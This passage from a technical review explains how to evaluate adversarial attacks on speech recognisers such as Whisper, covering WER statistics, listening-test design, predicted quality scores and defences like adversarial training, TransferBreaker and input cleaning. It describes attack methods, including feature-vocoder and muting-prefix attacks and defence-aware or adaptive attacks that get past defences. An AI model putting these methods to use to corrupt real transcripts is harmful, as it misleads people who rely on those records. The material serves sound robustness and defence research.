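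The simple formula for a success rate's confidence interval relies on each recording either passing or failing. It doesn't work for WER, because errors cluster and a single loop can add a dozen at once, so testers usually use the bootstrap. The tester draws recordings at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and computes the corpus-level WER. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The tester must draw whole recordings rather than single words, and whole speakers if each speaker contributed many recordings. To compare two attacks on the same recordings, the tester should compute the difference in WER between them for each sample.

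Nafez and colleagues omit error bars because repeating their adversarial training and evaluation would require too many resources. That is a fair reason not to measure variation between training runs, but a bootstrap on the existing transcripts can estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of test recordings in minutes.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues give a spread with each average, such as 0.047 ± 0.066 for the character distance. If the second number is the standard deviation across 100 sentences, it measures how much the distance varies between sentences. The standard error of the average would then be ten times smaller, about 0.007.

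### What to report

A report on an attack should give at least:

- the corpus-level WER on clean and attacked versions of the same recordings, with an interval for each and the normaliser used
- substitutions, deletions and insertions separately
- the number of empty transcripts, which stay in the WER as deletions
- the success rate at a threshold fixed before the test, on both clean and attacked recordings
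- the transcripts themselves, so that others can rescore them

The clean success rate matters most when the threshold is low. If a recogniser has a clean WER of 5% and its errors fall independently, about 40% of its transcripts of ten-word sentences will contain at least one error even without an attack (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but a rule that counts any error as a success would still count many ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

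Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a tester from choosing the most flattering one. If the empty transcript counts as a recogniser failure, the attack on the invented set succeeds on 60% of recordings at a CER threshold of 10% and on 40% at a threshold of 50%. The entry for that set would list a corpus-level WER of 60%, from 10 substitutions, 10 deletions (all from the empty transcript) and 7 insertions in 45 words.

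## Checking that people still hear the same words

One GATAS clip began as a synthetic voice saying "This is a grand season for hikes on the road". After the search altered the phoneme vectors, Whisper tiny output "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road", which counts as two errors in ten words. "Heiks" is certainly a mistake, because it sounds like "hikes" and isn't an English word. "Caesar" is less clear, because "season" needs only a different ending to become "Caesar". If a listener would now hear "Caesar" too, Whisper got the word right and the attack failed. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues judge that the audio has hardly changed to a human ear, but they base this on a spectrogram and did not ask anyone to write down the words.

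Comparing the transcript with the original words can't settle such a case. A tester has to ask listeners, and should keep three questions apart.

| Question | Automatic measures | Task for listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Does the audio sound clean? | DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS | Rate a clip on its own |
| Does it sound like the original? | SNR, PESQ | Compare it with the original |
| Do people hear the original words? | STOI, as a rough guide | Write down what they hear |

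The answers can differ. Speech on a crackling phone line sounds bad but may be perfectly understandable, and voice conversion changes the speaker but keeps the words. Only the answer to the last question determines whether a clip is an adversarial example, though the other two matter when the attacker also wants to go unnoticed.

### What the automatic measures compare

SNR compares recordings sample by sample, so even harmless resynthesis sharply lowers it. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) compares them using a model of hearing and gives a raw score from −0.5 to 4.5. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how understandable the speech is, from 0 to 1. *DriftSE* (2026) explains that PESQ and the extended version of STOI both need a clean reference aligned in time. A slight change of rhythm can therefore lower either score even if listeners wouldn't mind it.

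GATAS avoids this problem because it compares each clip with the unaltered synthetic version, which has the same timing. Someone testing the feature-vocoder attack could similarly use the resynthesis control as the reference, so that PESQ measures the effect of the perturbation without that of the vocoder.

STOI is most useful for added noise. Nafez and colleagues measured a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0 on about four hours of Polish speech attacked at 27 dB, and attributed the middling PESQ to faint hiss in the pauses between words. They did not run a listening test. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) call their noise imperceptible, also without a listening test, although it reached an SNR of about 15 dB in some cases. STOI also compares signals rather than words, and it is averaged over the whole clip, so one changed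 consonant in a ten-word sentence would barely affect the score.

DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS need no reference. Each is a network that learned from recordings people had rated, usually from 1 to 5, and it predicts the average rating, known as the mean opinion score (MOS). The training recordings differ:

- DNSMOS was designed for evaluating noise suppressors.
- NISQA's corpus covers distortions in communication networks, with over 14,000 samples and 97,000 ratings according to *WTMOS* (2026). NISQA also scores noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness separately.
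- UTMOS learned from the output of 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, note that it ranks whole systems much as listeners do, with a correlation above 0.9. Judging a single clip is harder.

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends labelling a predictor's scores "predicted MOS" and justifying the choice of predictor, because a predictor may be unreliable on speech unlike its training data. For example, *A Comparison of Deep Learning MOS Predictors for Speech Synthesis Quality* (2022) found that a network trained on NISQA's corpus judged synthetic speech less accurately than one trained on synthetic speech.

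### Whether predicted scores favour vocoders

The predictors have learned to penalise the hiss that noise attacks leave, but a vocoder's output tends to sound clean, so they might overrate its quality. They might also miss changes to the words, since they have no information about what the speaker said.

The evidence on sound quality is mixed. Two research groups collected both predicted quality scores and listeners' ratings for attacks that generate speech and for attacks that add noise.

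| Audio | Predictor | Predicted score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | UTMOS | 4.47 | 4.81 |
| PGD, same experiment | UTMOS | 4.44 | 3.73 |
| AudioShield, digital files | NISQA | 2.45 | 2.91 |
| AdvDDoS noise, digital files | NISQA | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| AudioShield, live | NISQA | 3.54 | 3.12 |
| AdvDDoS noise, live | NISQA | 1.07 | 1.80 |

UTMOS scores for GATAS and PGD barely differed, but listeners rated them a full point apart. On digital files, both predictors scored the generated speech lower than listeners did and the noisy speech higher. In the live test by Jin and colleagues, NISQA did the reverse. In the tests on digital files, listeners heard far fewer clips than the predictors scored, so small gaps mean little. These results show that the predicted scores can be wrong by half a point or more, but not that they consistently favour vocoders.

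The evidence about words is much clearer. In *Are These Even Words?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025), ten people transcribed 125 clips that several systems had generated from silent video of someone talking. The listeners' WER had a correlation with predicted quality of only 0.15 for UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS, and 0.01 for another predictor, DistillMOS. On real speech with added noise, DistillMOS tracked phoneme errors well, with a correlation of 0.77. A high DistillMOS score is therefore some evidence that people can understand a noisy recording, but almost none that they can understand generated speech. The researchers also generated gibberish, and neither predictor could distinguish it from real speech.

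Listeners' quality ratings can miss the same problem, so they can't replace asking listeners what a clip says. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to clean up degraded recordings. One entry rebuilt the speech with a generative model and a vocoder, and came first on DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and listeners' ratings. Yet a recogniser transcribed only 67.9% of characters correctly from its output, compared with 73.4% from the untreated recordings. Listeners rated only English clips, while the accuracy figures also cover other languages, including Japanese, on which this entry did badly.

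Predicted scores are least trustworthy when an algorithm has optimised for them. Huang and Toda deliberately degraded speech while keeping its UTMOS score high, by altering the waveform, codec latents, or a mel spectrogram that HiFi-GAN turned into audio. SMACK includes a predicted quality score in its objective, so a high score from that predictor would be weak evidence that the audio sounds natural. This is less of a problem for the feature-vocoder attack, which used these scores only to help choose its settings.

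### What listeners heard in the feature-vocoder attack

Liao and colleagues report predicted scores close to those of clean speech: 2.95 versus 3.07 on DNSMOS, 3.53 versus 3.71 on NISQA, and 3.59 versus 3.76 on UTMOS. They give no scores for the resynthesis control, so it is unclear how much of the small drop comes from the vocoder and how much from the perturbation.

They also recruited ten volunteers, who each judged two sets of 100 samples. In the first set, the volunteers heard clean and adversarial versions side by side and found 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. In the second, they heard only adversarial clips and found no marked distortion in 92%. The volunteers also transcribed adversarial audio, with a word error rate of 5.47%.

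The transcription result is the most important, because it limits how much of the attack's success could come from changed words. If d(a, b) is the smallest number of word edits that turns transcript a into transcript b, then

d(machine, listener) ≥ d(machine, original) − d(listener, original)

Whisper-small's WER was 75.43%, and the volunteers' was 5.47%. If the clips the volunteers transcribed were typical, Whisper-small's output differed from what they wrote by at least 75.43 − 5.47, or about 70 edits per hundred original words. This is a minimum because changing the machine's transcript into the volunteers' and then into the original can't take fewer edits than changing it directly into the original. Even if every volunteer's mistake reflected a real change in the audio, such changes could explain only a small part of Whisper-small's errors.

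Liao and colleagues do not report the volunteers' WER on clean speech, how many clips the volunteers transcribed, or whether they had already heard the clean versions. Hearing a sentence clearly first makes it easier to make out in a worse recording. But even if listeners who had not heard the clean versions had a WER of 20%, the gap would still be at least 55 edits per hundred words.

The 86% and 92% are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the volunteers flagged clean clips or heard a difference between two identical recordings. A volunteer who always answered "no difference" would rate every pair indistinguishable. The 8% of clips that were flagged would point to distortion from the attack or the vocoder if the volunteers flagged no clean clips, but not if they flagged clean clips just as often. The study also included no clips from other attacks, so it can't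 show that this one sounds better.

### What the GATAS ratings measure

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues asked ten people to rate 50 clips, ten from each of four attacks and ten of unaltered synthetic speech. GATAS clips averaged 4.81 for technical quality (noise, distortion and clarity), and the unaltered speech averaged 4.92. This is good evidence that the GATAS clips sound clean.

The second rating was for "semantic quality", from 1 for nonsensical or unintelligible speech to 5 for fully coherent speech. GATAS averaged 3.86, compared with 4.01 for the unaltered speech. Because listeners rated coherence, these scores don't show whether they heard the same words. If an attack turned "The boy was there when the sun rose" into "The toy was there when the sun rose", a listener could reasonably give both the same rating. The unaltered speech may have scored well below 5 because the test sentences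 are deliberately hard to predict and some sound odd.

Low ratings are more informative. Clips made by blending the waveform with random noise averaged 1.33 for semantic quality, and those from the adapted version of SMACK averaged 1.57, so listeners found most of them close to nonsense. The two attacks' success rates of 99% and 100% are therefore weak evidence about adversarial examples, since failing on speech that people can't follow either is hardly a flaw in a recogniser.

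Subtle attacks need more precise listening tests than drastic attacks do. Listener errors of a few percent hardly matter next to a WER of 75%, but they could be as large as the effect of GATAS, which changes very few characters. The inequality above would then guarantee nothing, and the tester would have to check individual words.

AudioShield's results have a similar gap. The person at the other end of the call needs to understand the speech, but Jin and colleagues asked 49 online participants only for quality ratings. A rating of 2.91 out of 5 doesn't show how many words a listener would catch, particularly since AudioShield mixes traces of another phrase into every sentence.

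### Comparing attacks at the same quality

Liao and colleagues' tuning rule requires only that all three predicted scores be at least 2.5, and the attacks ended up with quite different scores.

| Audio | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS | WER on Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3.07 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 4.75% |
| PGD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 | 61.06% |
| MI-FGSM | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 77.65% |
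| VMI-FGSM | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 | 78.84% |
| Muting prefix | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.73 | 99.52% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 | 75.43% |

MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, the strongest attacks that add noise throughout the recording, score just above the floor on NISQA and UTMOS, while the feature-vocoder attack scores about a point higher on both. Its better results on other recognisers therefore didn't come from lower predicted quality. If anything, the noise attacks were allowed to damage the audio more.

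The same table is weaker evidence that the feature-vocoder attack sounds better, because the tuning rule favored louder noise attacks until they reached the floor. At a smaller budget, the noise attacks would have sounded cleaner and raised WER less. The feature-vocoder attack probably stayed well above the floor because its grid of budgets jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. A value in between might have raised its WER without falling below the floor.

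Using a floor of 2.5 also assumes that the score means the same for every kind of damage, which was not true in Huang and Toda's listening test. Speech with random noise had a UTMOS score of 2.51, but their 14 listeners rated it 2.01. Speech altered through codec latents had a UTMOS score of 2.01, but the listeners rated it 3.50. A UTMOS floor of 2.5 would have admitted the noisy speech and excluded the codec-altered speech, which sounded better. Huang and Toda designed the codec alteration to lower the score, so ordinary attacks may cause smaller discrepancies. PESQ did much better in the same test, with a correlation of 0.90 with listeners' ratings of individual clips.

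A fairer comparison would limit every attack by its effect on listeners. The tester could run each attack at several strengths and choose the strongest at which listeners' WER is at most, say, two percentage points higher than on the original recordings. Automatic scores can first narrow the settings to a few, so listeners don't have to hear every one.

### Designing a listening test

The test needs at least three versions of each recording: the original, the resynthesis control and the adversarial clip. A fourth version with a waveform attack allows a comparison between attacks. The controls can be modeled on *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), which used 120 recordings in four versions, one without resynthesis and three passed through different resynthesis systems. If listeners make as many mistakes on the control as on the adversarial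 clip, the vocoder is causing them.

Each listener should hear a given sentence in only one version, because remembering the words would spoil the transcription. With 100 sentences and four versions, a listener transcribes 25 sentences in each version, and the assignment rotates from one listener to the next. Listeners should transcribe the sentences before rating them or comparing versions side by side. The sentences should also be hard to guess, since people fill in a damaged word from its context. A listener who knows the phrase "hiking season" might write "season" whatever the voice said.

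Twenty listeners would produce 500 transcripts per version, or 5,000 words if the sentences have ten words each. At a WER of 5%, independent errors would give a standard error of 0.31 points. Errors cluster by listener and by sentence, so suppose the standard error is twice that. The difference between two versions would then have a 95% margin of about 1.7 points. That is precise enough for an attack that raises a recogniser's WER to 75%, but not for one that changes only an occasional word.

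For subtle attacks, the tester can have five people transcribe each clip and then score it word by word. If at least four write "season", Whisper's "Caesar" is an error. If at least four write "Caesar", the attack has changed the word and Whisper is right. If fewer than four agree, the clip is ambiguous, and the tester should report it separately. Scorers should ignore listeners' spelling mistakes, since a misspelled word may still have been heard correctly.

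To find out whether people can hear a difference, an ABX test is better than asking them directly. The listener hears the original (A), the adversarial clip (B) and then one of the two again (X), and has to say which it was. Guessing gives 50% correct, and a cautious listener can't distort the result by always answering "no difference". If listeners really hear the difference in a share p of trials and guess in the rest, the proportion correct is

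c = p + (1 − p)/2

If listeners hear a difference in 14% of trials and guess on the rest, they will be correct in only 57% of trials, and reliably distinguishing that from chance takes about 400 trials. Using the resynthesis control as A would show whether the perturbation itself is audible.

Ratings of quality and similarity need separate questions. The 25 listeners in *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) rated naturalness, whether two clips had the same speaker, and whether they had the same accent. The test also included the original recordings. Some badly degraded clips are also useful for confirming that listeners use the whole scale and for catching those who aren't paying attention. Jin and colleagues discarded four of their 53 responses because the participants had given every clip the same score.

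A second recogniser can't replace the listeners, because the attack may mislead it too. The best automatic predictor of listeners' errors that de Oliveira and colleagues found transcribes the clip with an older recogniser and uses a language model to score how plausible the text is. Its correlation with the listeners' WER was 0.59, but a successful attack could make the predictor reject speech that people still understand.

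## Testing recognisers trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against adversarial examples. During training, the developer attacks the recogniser, pairs the resulting audio with the correct transcripts and adjusts the weights so that the recogniser gets the words right. With θ for the weights, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average, over training recordings (x, y), of the maximum, over x′ in A(x), of L(f_θ(x′), y)

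The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the worst audio in the perturbation set, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights to minimise the loss on that audio. Developers approximate the maximum with a short attack, such as ten steps of PGD. In standard adversarial training, they repeat the attack as the weights change, because noise that misled the model earlier may no longer work.

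Audio outside A(x) doesn't appear in this formula, so two recognisers can reach the same value and behave very differently on such audio. Even clean speech that has passed through a vocoder usually lies outside a set of quiet noises, so training on those noises doesn't guarantee that a recogniser will handle it well. In 2021, Żelasko and colleagues preferred other defences partly because, they warned, adversarial training can fail against attacks and threat models it did not include.

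### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

Training on one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple classification task. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1, and each input contains one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue equals the answer 95% of the time. Each weak clue averages only 0.03 in the direction of the answer, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak clues averages 300 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

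An attacker who may change every number by up to 0.06 can't flip the strong clue, but can move the sum of the weak ones from about 300 to about −300. An attacker who may change the numbers by 2 in total can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can hardly change the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak clues resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier for this task can have an average error rate below 50% across the two attacks, which is the rate it would get by always giving the same answer.

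Nobody has shown that quiet noise and feature-vocoder changes conflict in this way for speech. Adversarial training could make a recogniser more or less robust to attacks outside the training set, so a tester has to measure the effect.

### Four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small

Liao and colleagues tested their attack on four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small. They call the training methods cross-entropy adversarial training, decoding-trajectory adversarial training, dynamic margin weighting and translation-invariant training. The table gives the WER on English recordings from LibriSpeech. SlothSpeech is a denial-of-service attack that also adds noise to the waveform.

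| Attack | Undefended model | Range across the four trained versions | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% | 5.8% |
| Muting prefix | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% | 6.0% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% | 9.1% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 8.71–9.38% | 9.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 16.20–16.98% | 16.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% | 33.7% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% | 69.9% |

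The last two averages differ by 36.2 percentage points, the figure Liao and colleagues give in their abstract. The four versions barely differ under most attacks, so the training method seems to matter much less than the attack.

Liao and colleagues don't report which attack produced the training examples or how large its budget was. For translation-invariant training, they cite a paper that introduced an attack, so they presumably trained on examples from that attack. Without the training budget, the 33.7% for VMI-FGSM is hard to interpret. If the noise was within the limit used in training, the defence partly failed against noise of a size it was trained to resist. If the noise was louder, the VMI-FGSM test also went beyond what the models were trained on.

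### What the 36-point gap can and can't show

All the adversarial audio in this comparison came from attacks on the undefended Whisper-small. The low scores for PGD and the muting prefix therefore show only that these existing examples fail against the defended model. An attacker might still find new ones with an adaptive attack, which would run the same search on the defended model or a close copy of it.

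Nafez and colleagues gave Whisper-medium standard adversarial training on Polish speech. Noise computed on the public Whisper-medium raised the trained model's WER to 44.0%, but noise with the same 27 dB limit computed on the trained model itself raised it to 57.0%. If an adaptive VMI-FGSM attack gained as much on Liao and colleagues' models, the gap would shrink by about a third.

Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new recordings, with no attack) might also disable a muting prefix, since Wong and Shen's prefixes failed to transfer even between two small Whisper models. The missing control is a copy of Whisper-small fine-tuned on the same recordings without adversarial examples. Fine-tuning alone is less likely to explain robustness to noise spread through the recording. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned recognisers on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, the WER under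 noise from the public model was still about 82%, only 4 or 5 points lower than after 30 hours.

The result for the feature-vocoder attack is more reliable, because a competent adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. The attacker did not use the defended models and still caused a WER of 69.9% on them, only 5.5 points less than on the targeted model. The same audio caused a WER of only 40% on an undefended HuBERT recogniser, so a different architecture helped far more than adversarial training did. A resynthesis control for each trained version would show whether the training made it worse at handling vocoded speech, but that could hardly explain such a high WER.

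Liao and colleagues did not train any of the models on feature-vocoder examples. Their results therefore reveal a gap in these defences, but do not show that adversarial training cannot close it.

### Training against noise from the public model

Nafez and colleagues' defence, TransferBreaker, is meant to protect private, fine-tuned recognisers from noise computed on the public model they came from. Standard adversarial training computes its examples on the private model during training. TransferBreaker computes some of them on the frozen public model instead, because this attacker would compute the noise there.

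Training a private model only on noise from a public model may leave it vulnerable to attackers with access to the private model. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation. Suppose a recording has two samples, the private model's gradient is (3, 4), and the perturbation has length ε. The worst perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by 5ε, which standard adversarial training tries to reduce. If noise from the public model always points along the first sample, it raises the loss by only 3ε. Training on this noise alone could change the gradient to (0, 4). The noise would then have no effect, but an attacker with access to the private model could still raise the loss by 4ε.

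TransferBreaker therefore adds a second kind of example, which Nafez and colleagues call HybridGrad. Each example is built in ten steps from a mix of the two models' gradients. The public model's gradient has a weight of 95% in the first step and 50% by the last. This favours noise that misleads both models, and an attacker using a third model trained in a similar way is also more likely to find such noise.

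The last component is a penalty on shifts in the encoder's output. With h_b for the frozen public encoder, h_t for the private one and d for the number of values compared, the full training loss is

L(f_t(x), y) + 4 · L(f_t(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

The first two terms are the transcript losses on clean and attacked speech. The third penalises differences between the private encoder's output for attacked speech and the public encoder's output for the clean recording. Because this reference output stays fixed, the private encoder can't minimise the penalty by giving every recording the same output. At each training step, δ comes from either the public model or HybridGrad, chosen by coin toss. Using both at every step improved the results only slightly and almost doubled the training time.

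Training allowed noise down to an SNR of 22 dB, compared with 27 dB in the tests, so the training noise could have about three times the power. Nafez and colleagues chose the looser limit partly to make up for the short attack used in training.

Across four recognisers and three languages, WER under noise from the public model averaged 92.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 42.8% with standard adversarial training and 27.8% with TransferBreaker. The paper's own attack was not quite the strongest one tested. On Polish Whisper-medium it gave a WER of 24.2%, while a version that also applied random shifts, filters and similar transformations during the search reached 26.0%.

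### Letting the attacker copy the defence

The 27.8% comes from an attack that makes no use of the defence. Nafez and colleagues also tested their defence-aware attacker, using a surrogate trained with TransferBreaker on a public collection of audiobook recordings. The table gives WERs for Polish Whisper-medium. A dash means they report no figure for this model.

| Training | No attack | Noise from the public model | Noise from a defence-aware surrogate | Noise from the private model itself |
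|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Public-model examples only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Training only on noise from the public model gives the best result against that noise and the worst against an attacker with full access, as the calculation with two samples suggests, so relying on the third column alone would lead to the wrong choice of defence. TransferBreaker does 1.8 points worse in that column but 13.5 points better against the defence-aware surrogate.

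When the attacker knows the defence, TransferBreaker's WER still rises from 24.2% to 44.1%. Attacking six checkpoints of the surrogate at once gave 46.4%, and using a surrogate that was trained on the private model's own data and differed from that model only in the random seed gave 48.6%. Keeping the training data secret therefore protects the model much less than keeping the procedure secret, and an organisation that publishes its method loses that second protection.

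TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training also depends on the attacker. Nafez and colleagues tested the defence-aware attacker on only six of the twelve combinations of model and language covered by the 27.8% and 42.8% averages. On those six, TransferBreaker averages 24.0% and standard adversarial training 37.6% under noise from the public model, a gap of 13.6 points. When the attacker copies the defence, the reported averages are 43.1% and 45.0%, a gap of 1.9 points. When the attacker has full access to the private model, the two defences are within 0.6 points of each other in all four cases tested.

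TransferBreaker is a substantial improvement against an attacker who uses only the public model. Against a better-informed attacker, standard adversarial training gives nearly the same protection and takes 2.9 hours per pass through 30 hours of Polish speech, compared with 5.2 hours for TransferBreaker.

### Tests beyond quiet noise

Nafez and colleagues also varied the SNR limit from 17 to 37 dB, which changes the size of the perturbation set but not the kind of perturbation in it. Their only tests beyond bounded noise used two ordinary disturbances, background babble at 15 dB and AMR-NB, a codec for mobile phone calls, at 6.7 kilobits per second. Each pair of WERs in the table lists the result for ordinary fine-tuning first and TransferBreaker second.

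| Polish recogniser | Clean | Babble | Phone codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% / 12.0% | 12.9% / 13.2% | 17.8% / 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2% / 16.8% | 22.6% / 20.7% | 29.1% / 25.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% / 10.7% | 15.6% / 14.1% | 20.1% / 17.2% |

TransferBreaker's error rate rises less in every case, so the benefit extends somewhat beyond the noises in its training set. In babble, however, the ordinary Whisper-medium makes fewer errors overall. Reporting only the increase (1.2 points compared with 3.3) would make TransferBreaker look better there, so a tester should report both the increase and the total error rate.

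The phone codec is the closest of these tests to resynthesis, because it transmits a compact description of the speech from which the receiver rebuilds the sound. But it processes every recording the same way, without searching for the most damaging version. Nafez and colleagues did not test neural resynthesis or a feature-vocoder attack, so TransferBreaker's resistance to these is unknown.

### A speech tokenizer trained on attacked speech

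Another option is to train the part of a system that turns sound into vectors or tokens and leave the language model behind it alone. Zhang and colleagues did this with ROSETok, whose design follows the Descript Audio Codec. In the first stage, they added random noise to about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech and trained the tokenizer to rebuild the clean recording. They also trained its encoder to match the vectors that Whisper's encoder produces from the clean version:

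distillation loss = 1 − cos(z, z_clean)

Here z is ROSETok's encoding of the noisy speech, and z_clean is Whisper's encoding of the clean speech. The idea resembles TransferBreaker's encoder penalty, which also uses a frozen model's encoding of the clean recording as the target. The second stage was a short round of adversarial training on 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

To test the result, Zhang and colleagues connected each tokenizer to a small language model and trained that model on clean speech to identify what a speaker is asking for in a command. The scores below are for this task, and higher is better. StableToken, a tokenizer designed to withstand noise, scored highest of the rival tokenizers under attack.

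| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok after the first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok after both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

The first stage accounts for most of the improvement over StableToken, even though it included no adversarial examples. Tolerance of random noise can't fully explain this, because StableToken tolerates it at least as well. The second stage gained 15.5 points under attack but lost 3.6 points under random noise, a mild example of training for one kind of robustness reducing another.

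The 77.9 is a favourable figure because the second stage of training used the same attack as the test. T-SemAttack also doesn't compute its noise on ROSETok. An adaptive version would add ROSETok's encoder to the four feature extractors in the attack, and its noise might do considerably more damage. The 62.4 is more informative about unfamiliar attacks, since the first-stage model had not been trained on T-SemAttack, but the noise in that test wasn't computed on ROSETok either. Zhang and colleagues say that ROSETok is not a complete mitigation and that its robustness depends on the training data and the threat model.

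Identifying a command is also much easier than transcribing a sentence, so these scores can't be converted into a WER or compared with Liao and colleagues' results. To test transcription, researchers would have to connect ROSETok to a full recogniser and include resynthesised speech.

### Training on more than one kind of change

The obvious way to defend against the feature-vocoder attack is to include its examples in training. In image recognition, Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways to train on several types of perturbation. One uses only the most damaging attack for each input, and the other uses all the attacks and averages the losses. Models trained the first way usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher under each attack than models trained for that attack alone.

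Later methods reduced the difficulty but did not remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents a method that picks the most damaging of three kinds of noise at each step of the attack. It raised accuracy on small colour photographs from 40.6% to 47.0% when the attacker could choose among the three. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes training on one kind of change as overfitting to it, and proposes a randomised scheme whose computation doesn't grow with the number of kinds. These are old results on small images, so they are weak evidence about speech.

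Computing time is probably not the main obstacle for speech. Liao and colleagues' attack might take 2 seconds per recording with the ten steps that Nafez and colleagues use in training, instead of the usual 50. At that rate, 10,000 recordings would need under six hours on one graphics processor. If the developer computed the examples on a frozen public model, they could be reused for several passes through the data. TransferBreaker's encoder penalty would also carry over easily, because the feature-vocoder attack doesn't change the timing of the speech.

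Testing such a model would need some care, for reasons that the image results illustrate:

- The model might learn to cope with one vocoder's sound and nothing else. In Żelasko and colleagues' experiments, training on resynthesised speech lowered DeepSpeech 2's WER on clean speech passed through the same vocoder from 17.0% to 11.3%. The test should therefore include an encoder and a vocoder that were absent from training.
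- The model might merely make gradients useless to the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on three kinds of noise, and it appeared robust until attacks that don't use gradients brought its accuracy down to 52%. A query-only attack such as GATAS can check for this in speech.
- The attacker might combine changes, for example by adding quiet noise to the vocoder's output. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing noise with small rotations can do more damage than the worse of the two alone, even when the attacker has to split a single budget between them.

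### The cost on ordinary speech

Adversarial training usually makes a recogniser somewhat worse when nobody is attacking it. On clean English speech, Liao and colleagues' adversarially trained models make about a fifth more errors than the original Whisper-small, with an average WER of 5.8% compared with 4.75%. Some of this increase could come from the fine-tuning itself, since Liao and colleagues did not test a copy fine-tuned without adversarial examples.

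Nafez and colleagues included ordinary fine-tuning as a control. Averaged over their twelve combinations, the clean WER was 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9% with TransferBreaker and 20.3% with standard adversarial training. Comparing a defended model only with the public one can hide this increase. On Polish, TransferBreaker lowered Whisper-medium's clean WER from the public model's 15.3% to 12.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 9.6%.

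Whether the cost is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. If a share p of recordings carries noise from the public model, and recordings are of similar length, the overall WER is

(1 − p) · clean WER + p · attacked WER

With Nafez and colleagues' averages, TransferBreaker makes fewer errors overall only if p, the share of recordings that are adversarial, exceeds 2.5/67.3, or about 3.7%. A service that transcribes millions of ordinary calls might never receive that high a share. But the calculation treats every error as equally harmful, and an attacker who wants to corrupt a court record needs to alter only one recording.

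## Testing defences that clean the audio first

Input cleaning alters the recording before transcription and leaves the recogniser unchanged. An operator can therefore use it to protect a recogniser that would be too expensive to retrain, or combine it with adversarial training. When Liao and colleagues put four such defences in front of Whisper-small, their feature-vocoder attack still caused a WER of 57% to 79%. To tell whether cleaning can stop the attack, we also need to know what each cleaner removes and how well the attack would have worked if Liao and colleagues had designed it to get past the cleaners.

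### What each cleaner assumes

A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a cut-off, on the assumption that the attack depends on them more than the recogniser does. Wong and Shen found that a cut-off between 6,500 and 7,000 hertz weakened a muting prefix on the smallest English Whisper model, while mu-law compression, a telephone technique that stores each sample more coarsely, had no effect. They ran most of their tests only once and did not recompute the prefix with the filter in place. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the noise in the frequencies it keeps. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that PGD noise computed through a low-pass filter reduced a spoken-digit classifier's accuracy from 100% to 1%, as low as with no defence.

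*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. This assumes that small alterations change the transcripts of adversarial examples more than those of ordinary speech. One of the five transformations studied converts the audio to a mel spectrogram and back, which requires estimating the phase and frequency detail that the spectrogram omits. Against attacks that did not take the detector into account, this version correctly classified 100% of recordings for three targeted attacks and 92% for a universal noise.

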